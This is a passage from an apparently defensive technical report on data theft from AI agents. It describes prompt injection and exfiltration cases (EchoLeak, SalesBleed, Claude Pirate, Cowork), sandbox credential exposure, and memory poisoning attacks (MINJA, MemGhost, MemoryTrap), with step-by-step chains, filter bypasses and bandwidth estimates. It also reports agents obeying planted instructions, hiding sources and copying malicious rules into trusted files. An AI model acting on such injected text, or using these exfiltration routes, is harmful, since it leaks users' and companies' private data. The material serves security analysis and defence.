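Companies commonly respond to these channels by permitting only domains they trust. EchoLeak got past such a list, along with several other safeguards. Aim Labs, then the research department of the company Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Copilot could not send email on its own, and outsiders could not talk to it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how a single email got data out anyway, in five crossings:

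1. **Into the mailbox.** Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions. The researchers worded their email as though it were addressed to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
2. **Into the context.** Copilot retrieves material that resembles the user's question. The email was long, with sections on onboarding, leave and other common office topics, and each section repeated the instructions. Many different questions would therefore bring it up.
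3. **From private data into an address.** The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and add it to an address on the attacker's server.
4. **Onto the screen.** Copilot removed external links from its replies, but the filter knew only the usual Markdown notation. A less common form, which puts the address on a separate line, got past it. This worked for images too, so nobody had to click.
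5. **Out of the browser.** The page had a content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load things from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address that a caller gave it. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams delivered the secret to the attacker.

Ravia calls the third crossing an "LLM scope violation" because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. The other four crossings depended on particular gaps that Microsoft could close, although a classifier for natural language will always have some gaps.

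The attack was "zero-click" in that the user did not have to open the email or click anything, but the user did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. The theft was only a demonstration, though on a real product, and Microsoft reported no affected customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

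Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Reddy and Gujral mention two changes, partly from second-hand sources. Copilot began stripping the unusual links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's external communications in some contexts. Such changes make particular routes harder to use, but the model is still as easy to confuse as before.

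*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more zero-click chains that the same team, now at Cato Networks, found in Copilot. One of them again used an image and a permitted domain. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the browser loaded an image through Microsoft's Bing, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

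In another chain, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with the secret in it, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A team that watches only what the agent does during a conversation would miss the leak. The third chain ran a program that opened its own connection from Copilot's code sandbox.

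Microsoft patched the three chains between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no customers harmed. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That seems fair, since Microsoft had a year's warning about both the assistant and the technique. But researchers found these flaws and Microsoft fixed them before anyone is known to have used them.

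### SalesBleed

In 2025, the security company Noma found a similar attack, called ForcedLeak, on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work on customer records. The attack began with a public web form and sent data out through an image. Salesforce allowed images to load only from permitted domains, but one of those domains had expired. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the domain cost $5. Salesforce corrected its list and, as Willison (2025) explains, added Trusted URLs to stop its agents from producing links to untrusted domains.

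SalesBleed, which Zenity disclosed on 24 September 2026, bypassed Trusted URLs. It started with the same feature, Web-to-Lead, which turns submissions to a form on a company's website into sales leads in its customer database. A stranger submitted the form with hidden instructions in it. The submission crossed the trust boundary without a login and then looked like any other record the company owned.

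The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent then read them as part of its task and queried other records. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) notes that the agent in the researchers' environment could access the customer accounts table as well as the leads. A task about one new enquiry could therefore expose data about existing customers. The demonstration took company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Zenity's warning that the instructions could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

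The agent wrote the data into an image address. Trusted URLs should have removed that address, but *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the data out in the request. Even after the request had left, Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content, so an employee who saw the notice would reasonably conclude that the defence had worked.

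Poireault describes the data leaving through DNS, while Antipov describes a request for an image. The two accounts may be compatible, because a browser normally looks up a server's name before requesting an image from it, and either step can carry data. The difference matters for defence because, if the secret is in the server's name, blocking the image request after the lookup is too late.

A second version used Slack, the workplace messaging service. Slack's servers, rather than the employee's computer, fetch the pages behind links to build previews. A link with data in its address therefore leaked that data as soon as it appeared in a message, which makes links as dangerous as images. The researchers also found that the agent could reply in Slack threads without confirmation and without showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send colleagues fraudulent messages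 from a source they trust.

The planted lead stayed in the database, so its instructions could take effect any time the victim's staff asked the agent to process it. These repeated requests make a low success rate per attempt less reassuring.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. Slack messages then began to show who had initiated them, and by 21 September the riskier Slack actions required the user's confirmation by default. Public reports showed no sign that criminals had used the attack. These fixes address the paths by which data left and the messages sent without approval. Strangers can still submit text that an Agentforce agent will read, because the form is meant to collect it.

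### How much data fits

An address seems a poor way to steal a document. A rough calculation shows how poor, and why it often doesn't matter.

A 16-character password is far shorter than a ten-page document, which has 30,000 characters at 500 words a page and six characters a word, including the space.

A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, with at most 63 between dots. If the attacker's domain takes up 16 characters, 233 are left for data after counting the dots. DNS names do not reliably preserve capital letters, so the attacker uses an alphabet of 32 symbols, each carrying 5 bits. That gives 233 × 5 = 1,165 bits, or 145 whole bytes. A few bytes are needed to number the pieces so that the attacker can reassemble them, which leaves room for about 140 characters of plain English text at one byte each.

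Web addresses can hold more data. Web standards recommend that software handle addresses of at least 8,000 characters, but some programs accept far fewer, so 2,000 is a cautious figure. The server's name and path might take 50 of these, leaving 1,950. Each space in the text becomes a three-character code, so an average word and the space after it take eight characters instead of six. The address can therefore carry about 1,950 × 6/8, or 1,460, characters of text.

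| Channel | Text per call | Calls for the password | Calls for the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | About 140 characters | 1 | 215 |
| Web address of 2,000 characters | About 1,460 characters | 1 | 21 |
| Web address of 8,000 characters | About 5,960 characters | 1 | 6 |
| Email or shared document | The whole document | 1 | 1 |

Stealing the document by web address is quite practical, since a single reply could contain 21 images. Stealing it by DNS lookup is harder, because someone watching the DNS logs might notice 215 strange names under one domain, and a model encoding 30,000 characters without running code will probably make mistakes.

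The password presents almost none of these difficulties, because it fits in one lookup and so leaves no pattern of repeated requests to notice. A 256-bit encryption key takes 52 symbols, which fit into a single part of a name. The six-digit codes that people use to confirm a login are shorter still, and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) lists such codes among the things its researchers could take from Copilot after one click on a link. A thief with a working password may also be able to log in and download the ten pages without the agent.

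An agent can also reduce the amount of data an attacker has to extract. Ordinary malware that steals files often has to send a lot of material for the attacker to sort through later, but a language model can sort it first. EchoLeak's instructions left Copilot to choose the most sensitive item. A 200-word summary of a merger plan may be all the attacker wants, and its roughly 1,200 characters fit into one web address or nine DNS lookups.

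Attackers can send in far more text than they can get out. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the form's description field accepts about 42,000 characters, which is enough for very detailed instructions to extract one short secret. Limiting the length of addresses would therefore slow the theft of documents but do almost nothing to prevent the theft of passwords.

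### What content scanning and domain lists miss

A company can scan what comes in, what goes out, or both. EchoLeak's email got past the incoming scan because it read like normal office mail. Sometimes the incoming text doesn't contain the request for data. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot in which the first prompt only told Copilot to contact the attacker's server. The server supplied the later commands, so nobody could tell from the first prompt what the attacker would take.

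Scanners that check outgoing data usually look for recognisable patterns, such as card numbers or the standard beginnings of secret keys. They catch careless leaks and some attacks. But a model can translate a secret, spell it backwards or split it between several requests, and a merger plan has no standard pattern. In the example with sixty links, the scanner would find nothing, because the agent's choice of links carries the information.

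The scan also has to finish before the data can leave. In SearchLeak, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the browser requested an image before Copilot had cleaned the reply. Applications often display replies as the model writes them, so a filter that waits for the complete text can run too late. Antipov mentions a related flaw in Kiro, a coding tool, where data could reach an attacker's server before the user approved the action.

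PromptArmor makes a good case for removing untrusted addresses before display. The browser never requests an address that the filter has already replaced, so the filter doesn't need to recognise secrets. But it must identify addresses and their domains the same way the browser does. EchoLeak exploited a mismatch in what counted as an address, and SalesBleed exploited a mismatch in which domain an address belonged to. PromptArmor's analysis covers only Agentforce's chat inside the Salesforce web application, so replies shown elsewhere, such as in Slack, may not have the same protection.

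Even a filter that reads every address correctly can check only where a request goes first. Teams and Bing forwarded requests to other servers. ForcedLeak's domain was on the allowlist because of its former owner. Many trusted services also host content for anyone who signs up. Microsoft's allowlist for Copilot permitted every SharePoint site, including those of other organisations. Before the researchers settled on Teams, they had a working version of EchoLeak that used their own SharePoint site, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the site first.

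## What changes when the agent can run code

Most of the attacks so far leaked data through a tool with a fixed purpose, such as displaying an image or opening a pull request. The office assistant's mail tool also has a fixed purpose, since it sends a message whatever recipient, subject and body the model supplies. A tool that runs code has no fixed purpose, because the program it is given determines what it does.

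Suppose the user asks which supplier raised its prices most. The assistant writes a short program that reads a spreadsheet, calculates the changes and prints a table. With the same permission, it could write a program that reads every file it can access, compresses them, encodes the result and sends it to a stranger's server. This theft would take one permitted call to the code tool, whereas with fixed tools it would take several calls, and a reviewer could restrict each tool separately.

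Code also makes stolen data easier to disguise, since a program can encode a long document without errors. In a simulated attack in 2025, Unit 42 instructed the agent to encode stolen credentials before displaying them, because most leading models have safeguards against printing secrets.

Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validating its output before running it. The advice is sensible, but validation is hard because useful programs also open files and make network requests.

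### What a running program inherits

A running program, or process, normally inherits settings and access from its surroundings. The tool's description leaves out most of them.

| What the process inherits | What an attacker may gain | What the tool's description may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables, which are named settings that programs can read | Passwords and API keys | The variables and their contents |
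| Access tokens, including those for a cloud account | Storage, databases and further secrets | That a token is available, and what it permits |
| Mounted files, which are folders shared with the sandbox | Documents, source code and stray key files | What is in the folder, even if it gives the path |
| Network access | Internal servers and a way out | Which destinations the sandbox permits |
| Package managers, which download and install software | A way to bring in a stranger's code | What a package does when it installs |

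Unit 42's test system was an investment assistant whose code tool drew charts of a user's portfolio. The tool also had access to a cloud account, which one wouldn't expect from its job of drawing charts. Cloud providers run a metadata service at an internal address, where a virtual machine can look up information about itself and request an access token for its service account, the identity it uses with other cloud services. Code written by the agent could make the same request.

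Environment variables can hold credentials as well as ordinary settings. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* found that ten environment variables in a hosted agent's container (an isolated environment for running programs) held the credentials for its network proxy, which relays the container's traffic. The token in those credentials listed the hosts that the container could contact, so an intruder could read it to see which hosts to try sending data to.

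The cloud permissions can be very broad. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) examined the default role in a starter kit for Amazon's agent service. The role could read every file store in the customer's account and every password in its secrets manager, and had full access to one of Amazon's database services. One reason is that several parts of the service can use the same role. The part that connects agents to other tools may need stored passwords, but the code interpreter does not.

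Code running in the sandbox mode of Amazon's interpreter could use the interpreter's role to reach file storage, which customers had asked for, and until April 2026 it could also leak data through DNS lookups. Amazon had advertised the mode as "complete isolation with no external access", so a reviewer who trusted that description would have missed both paths.

Willison found from inside Claude's code sandbox that a strict allowlist limited its network access. He later found the full list on a help page, and it included GitHub, Anthropic's own API and the main package registries for Python and JavaScript. Packages can run commands during installation, so an agent that is allowed to install them is in effect allowed to run code written by strangers.

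### Three failures that need different repairs

When an agent that runs code leaks a secret, the cause may be the model, the software around it, or a connection that the sandbox allows. People often confuse these causes and fix the wrong one.

| Failure | Does the attack depend on what the model chooses? | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone persuades the model to run harmful code | Yes | Who can put text in front of the model, or what its code can reach |
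| The tool's own software has an ordinary flaw | No | The faulty software |
| A sound sandbox permits a connection that carries data out | Usually | What the connection allows |

### A persuaded model: Cline

Cline is a coding agent whose source code is in a public GitHub repository. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort incoming issues. This agent could run shell commands, and any GitHub user could file an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an issue title could therefore trick Claude into running an attacker's commands.

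The sorting job only had permission to read the repository and write to issues, but it shared a cache (saved files that speed up later jobs) with the nightly release job. An attacker could flood the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then plant altered ones. The release job would load those files and run the attacker's code, which could then access the keys for publishing Cline.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published his report on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing the keys, staff deleted the wrong token for npm, a JavaScript package registry, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

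That version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline calls the addition of OpenClaw benign and found no theft of user data. But OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the machine it runs on, and whoever held the token could have published something much worse. The blog post that LWN quotes says the attacker got the token through an issue title. Cline explains how that could happen but does not identify the attacker.

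The shell worked as designed when it ran the commands it received, so it had no flaw to patch. Cline removed the sorting agents and decided that any future ones would have no shell.

### A flaw in the tool's own software: Codex

OpenAI's Codex had a vulnerability that attackers could exploit without persuading the model to do anything. Codex runs each task in a container that copies the user's code from GitHub and logs in with a short-lived token, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). Researchers at BeyondTrust found that Codex did not properly sanitize the names of branches, which are separate lines of work within a repository.

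An attacker could hide commands in a branch name, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. The commands ran inside the Codex container and could retrieve the GitHub token. Special characters hid them in the user interface. The researchers also automated the theft, so they could take tokens from several users of one repository before the tokens expired. They reported the vulnerability in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it quickly.

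This is command injection, a close relative of SQL injection, and programmers can prevent it in much the same way.

The version of Codex that runs on a developer's own machine had a different flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) reports that version 0.23.0 and earlier loaded configuration files from a project folder without asking and ran any commands in them. Anthropic received three reports of similar flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, which could run an attacker's code before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented these attacks.

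### A permitted connection: Claude's file service

In October 2025 Johann Rehberger got data out of Claude's code sandbox without breaking it. The default network setting, "package managers only", also allowed connections to Anthropic's API. His Embrace The Red post *Claude Pirate* describes how a document with hidden instructions led Claude to save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Anthropic's file service. The instructions included the attacker's API key, so the file went to the attacker's account.

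One upload could carry 30 megabytes, enough for about a thousand of the ten-page documents in the earlier calculation. The attack was unreliable until Rehberger made the request look more ordinary. Before that, Claude often refused, apparently because the API key was readable. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but confirmed five days later that such flaws were in scope.

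The same route then appeared in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack that used nearly invisible text in a Word document. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate from the user's folder to the attacker's account without needing anyone's approval.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* summarizes the Cowork case: "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because permitting a domain permits everything the domain can do, including file uploads to other people's accounts.

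Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, which passes requests to the API only if they carry that machine's own session token. It could not make this check on its servers, where requests from Cowork look like any other customer's. Better resistance to injection would also have helped, since the theft worked only if the model obeyed the document. But the new proxy rejects the attacker's key even when the model obeys.

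### The study behind the "19 flaws"

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 frameworks for building applications on language models and found 20 flaws in ten of them. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, which means that an outsider can run programs on someone else's machine, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Surveys of agent security, including Dehghantanha's, cite the finding slightly differently, as 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 frameworks.

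The researchers started from functions that execute code, such as Python's "exec" and "eval". Their software traced calls backwards through each framework to the functions that application developers use, and the researchers then checked by hand whether an outsider's input could reach the code-executing functions. Auto-GPT was the only framework without such a flaw, because it ran code in a separate container, but other researchers had already found a way out of that container.

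An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws with a prompt, unlike the Codex branch-name flaw. Many of the frameworks ran whatever code the model wrote on the application's server without any checks, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to write malicious code. PandasAI, a framework for answering questions about data tables, had its own sandbox, but the researchers escaped it using ordinary Python features.

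Liu and colleagues also tested 51 applications and broke into 17. In 14 of those, they could take control of the server. Most of the applications kept their OpenAI keys in environment variables, where one command could list them. The success rate does not describe applications in general, because the researchers looked for ones likely to use the vulnerable functions, and 13 of the 51 did not work properly. The framework versions they tested date from 2023 and early 2024.

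More recent evidence suggests that ordinary software flaws persist. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied GitHub's security advisories for software that uses language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of data, with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to language models. This may be partly because advisories record faulty code, and a shell can run a command that an attacker has tricked a model into issuing without any fault in the shell's code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 116 vulnerabilities into those with a model in the loop and those in the surrounding software.

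### Credentials in the office assistant's sandbox

The office assistant's sandbox started without secrets, but its network access already made it an exit.

Hostile text can reach the assistant through the inbox, a web page or a shared file. Private data can come from the inbox, the company's files or the saved notes, and it can leave by email, in the address of a web page the assistant requests or through the sandbox's network. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of entry point, data source and exit.

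Suppose the company wants the assistant to chart sales figures, and an engineer puts a database password in the sandbox. The password is a fourth private source, bringing the number of combinations to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. Some of the nine new combinations don't use the sandbox's network, because a program's output goes back into the context, and the model can then put the password in an email.

The true increase is probably larger, because the password may open other data. If it also works for the customer records and the payroll, a program in the sandbox can read those as well as the sales figures. Counting each as a private source gives seven in all, and 3 × 7 × 3 = 63 combinations to check. Some of them may not work as attacks, but the increase came from a single line the engineer added to a settings file.

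### Whether a sandbox settles the matter

A good sandbox reduces some of the risks of letting an agent run code, because a harmful program inside it can't read the rest of the host's disk or damage the host's other software. Good sandboxes are available, and Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable. The part that failed in the Cowork case, it reports, was a proxy it had built itself.

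A sandbox protects what is outside it, but it doesn't stop a program from misusing the files, tokens and connections placed inside it for the agent. Cline's sorting agent ran in a temporary environment that could not change the source code, but an attacker could still reach the publishing keys through a shared cache.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed that a model may do little to protect secrets within its reach. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude followed these instructions in 24 of 25 runs. Because they came from the user, a detector of injected instructions would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the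 theft, by blocking the connection and keeping the credentials out of reach.

An empty, disconnected sandbox is enough for a program that only does arithmetic, but the office assistant's user wants charts of real sales figures. A compromise is to copy in only the figures needed for the task and keep the database password outside. A hostile program could still steal those figures, but it could not log in to the database for more. Cowork similarly keeps credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

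Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor what it was doing. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also kept the security software out. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but by then any stolen data has left.

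## Memory, files and databases as delayed paths

The attack on Cline needed one job that could plant files in a cache and a later job, with more authority, that would load them. An agent's memory can connect two sessions in the same way, using only text. The office assistant's notes, the company's shared files and any database the assistant can write to can all provide this connection.

In an attack, an agent's memory, a file or a database can hold an instruction that takes effect in a later session, or hold private data until someone else reads it.

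### Poisoned memory, poisoned indexes and shared stores

In memory poisoning, an attacker inserts text into the agent's memory of its user and past work. The agent normally writes this memory itself, so the attacker has to get the agent to save the text or change the files some other way.

Index poisoning targets the documents an agent searches. Many agents find documents by retrieval, in which software turns each document and each question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the software picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the agent's context. An attacker who can add a document will write it to resemble questions that people are likely to ask, as the EchoLeak researchers did with their long email about common office topics. According to Dehghantanha, the attacker usually needs to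 be able to change the collection. For a company's own documents this may take inside access, but anyone can edit an open wiki.

A shared store can also be an exit. If an injected instruction makes the assistant copy contract prices into a project document that the supplier can open, the supplier can read them a week later without the assistant ever sending a message. The exit may also open after the assistant has written the data, for example if a colleague shares the document with the supplier the following month. The assistant's notes, which only the user can read at first, become a sink if the user shares them with a team that includes a contractor. A search that ignores access rights can also create an exit by returning documents that the person asking is not entitled to see.

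An agent's memory can also be a direct target for data theft. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes vulnerabilities in ChatGPT that could have let an attacker extract private information from users' saved memories.

### A delayed attack, step by step

Suppose the company follows Meta's Rule of Two and divides the office assistant's work into two kinds of session. In a research session, the assistant can fetch web pages and add notes, but it can't open mail, files or old notes. In an office session, it can search files, read notes and send mail, but it can't fetch pages or read the inbox.

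1. On Monday, in a research session, the user asks for background on a supplier. The assistant opens a page with hidden text about where to send reports on that supplier.
2. The assistant saves a note about the supplier, which includes the attacker's address as the user's preferred destination for reports.
3. The session ends and its context disappears. The attacker can now take the page down.
4. On Thursday, in an office session, the user asks for a summary of the supplier's contract for Dana. The software loads the notes about that supplier.
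5. The assistant searches the files, writes the summary and sends it to Dana, with a copy to the attacker's address.

The research session takes untrusted input and can change state, but has no private data. The office session has private data and can send mail, and it satisfies the rule if the company counts its own notes as trusted. Together, the two sessions have all three properties, because the note carries the attacker's text from one to the other.

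Private data can also cross between sessions. If research sessions could read old notes, an office session might save the contract prices in a note, and a hostile page in a later research session could make the assistant write those prices into a web address. The research session would then have private data even though nobody gave it access to the files. A reviewer should therefore assume that any session that reads a store is exposed to everyone who could have influenced the store's contents and has access to any private data saved there.

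Like the planted lead in SalesBleed, a stored instruction also has another chance to work each time the agent loads it. If the assistant obeys a poisoned note in 5% of the sessions that load it, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The session in which the data leaked would contain no hostile page, so an investigator would have to trace the note back to the earlier session it came from.

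Researchers have demonstrated this kind of continuing theft on ChatGPT. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* showed how untrusted text could plant a memory that made the macOS app leak everything the user typed and every reply, including in future chats. OpenAI fixed the app. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later version in which the user shared a file with ChatGPT, which saved the file's instructions to its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering any question.

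### The first experiments: AgentPoison and MINJA

Early experiments assumed an attacker with a lot of access. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed the attacker could add entries to the store and get a short trigger phrase into the user's request. They searched for a phrase that would move any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The poisoned entries contained the same phrase, so they were the closest entries to those requests. Ordinary requests still retrieved ordinary entries.

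The attack needed only 20 poisoned entries among 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 for an agent that handled medical records. In 81% of tests, everything the agent retrieved was poisoned, and 63% of tests ended in the harm the attacker wanted. However, an ordinary outsider can't put the required phrase into someone else's request. The study is better evidence that a few poisoned entries are enough than that an attacker can easily add them.

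Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both of these assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The agent saves past questions with its reasoning and retrieves similar ones as examples when a new question arrives.

In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and claims that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent accepts the claim and saves the question and its reasoning to memory. The attacker then asks more questions, each with less of the claim, and the agent fills in the missing part from the earlier records. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a genuine user asks for A's prescription, the agent may follow those examples and return B's.

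With 10 or 15 attack queries for each target, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the attacker's result. But the memories were nearly empty at the start, and only 30 to 50 harmless queries were mixed in with the attacks. Raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% in one medical test, but barely changed the results on two other datasets. A busy service might therefore be harder to poison, though *InjecMEM* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one interaction.

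### Attacks on deployed assistants

MemoryTrap, an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, changed the agent's memory files directly instead of persuading the model to save something. According to Cisco, whose researchers found the attack, it began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a repository and approved the installation of its npm packages. One package ran an installation script that overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each file into its system prompt, the instructions with the most authority. The script also changed the user's shell settings to turn memory on at every launch, even if the user had disabled it.

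In the demonstration, the poisoned agent recommended putting a secret API key directly in a source file and gave no warning. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This boundary is defensible for a program on someone's own computer, since such a script could do plenty of other damage. But a user who deletes the malicious package may not think to check the agent's memory. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler describes how one poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to subagents (agents started by another agent). OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* uses the case to illustrate "Memory & Context Poisoning",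 a category in OWASP's top ten risks for agents.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that research teams published four kinds of attack on agents within about ten days in July 2026, including poisoned memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented MemGhost that month, an attack that needs only the victim's email address and one email. It succeeds only if the assistant saves a false memory, does not tell the user, and acts on the memory in a later session.

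The researchers trained a model to write such emails by testing its attempts on a simulated personal assistant they had built. They then sent the finished emails to real agent software, with no chance to adjust them. When the assistant checked the inbox on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Claude's agent software with Sonnet 4.6. When a user was present and had asked about the mail, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

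These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidate memories that changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly. An attacker using a different false memory might succeed less often. Still, the attacker needs no access beyond the ability to send the user an email.

A study from the same month seems to contradict this, but the two are compatible. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to use outside content to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite their own memory files. But they tried this only in an initial exploration, before studying what happens once the malicious text is already in the files. Zhang and colleagues also tested simple handwritten attacks, and none of them succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An automated search that kept revising its emails succeeded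 in up to 40% of cases against GPT-5.4, but only MemGhost succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. A team that tries only a few obvious injections against its assistant's memory will therefore probably overestimate its security.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules an agent has saved still affect its decisions after their source is removed. In one case, an imported note named a different company as the recipient of expense payments. The researchers removed the note and asked for a routine expense summary in a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, the agent followed the planted rule in 59% to 76% of the cases where it had saved one from outside content. In more than half of these cases, it also completed the user's task with no visible sign of trouble.

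The first task in this test asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which made saving the rule easier than it would normally be. The main tests also used older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a smaller test with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, an agent that had seen the attacker's image once on a web page later favoured the attacker's product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean.

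| Attack | What the attacker plants | What access this takes | Does an ordinary outsider have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 2, 4 or 20 entries | Adding to the store and putting a phrase in the user's request | Rarely |
| MINJA | Records from 10 or 15 queries per target | An account on an agent with shared memory | Yes, if anyone can sign up |
| MemoryTrap | New contents for every project's memory file | A package that a developer agrees to install | Yes, but the developer has to install it |
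| MemGhost | One email | The user's email address | Yes |
| MemHarmBench | One message, document or web page | Content that the agent reads while learning a convention | Sometimes |

### Three hard cases

**Planted instructions can survive summarization.** Memory software often condenses a session before saving it, so *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a planted instruction survives word for word, in a transformed version with the same meaning, or only in fragments. All five memory systems tested were susceptible, although they store information in different ways. Condensing can help the attacker by removing odd phrasing that might have alerted a filter and making the instruction read like the agent's own note.

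Searching the memory for the attacker's words will not find such a note. Wang and colleagues counted paraphrases as saved rules, but their check may still have missed some rules. In their image test, the agent made the attacker's choice in six cases where the check had found no saved rule. The influence may instead have reached the later session by another route.

Suppose the user opens the note about the supplier, corrects a phone number and leaves the attacker's address in place. The software now records the user as the last person to edit the note. Treating the whole note as the user's would give the attacker's line the user's authority, but treating it all as untrusted would discard the user's correction. The software would have to track the origin of each line, and even that would not show whether the user had read the address and accepted it as correct.

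Agents can obscure the origin of text in the same way. In one of Gadgil and colleagues' tests, a project file contained an instruction to install an outdated package with known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2 did not install it, but copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace. When Opus 4.7 found a rule to promote a credit card, it refused to follow the rule and offered to delete it, but left it in the file in nine of ten trials. Leaving the rule in place respects the user's ownership of the file, but a weaker model might obey the rule in the next session.

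If a company's support agent saves solved cases and retrieves similar ones for every customer, one customer can plant a misleading case that affects another, as in MINJA. The database can also leak data if an injected instruction makes the agent write one customer's details into a case that it later retrieves for the attacker. Each write is a legitimate update by the company's own agent. The company could save only general lessons from each case, but the agent has to decide what counts as general, and an attacker can influence that decision.

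### What labels, expiry and separation fail to catch

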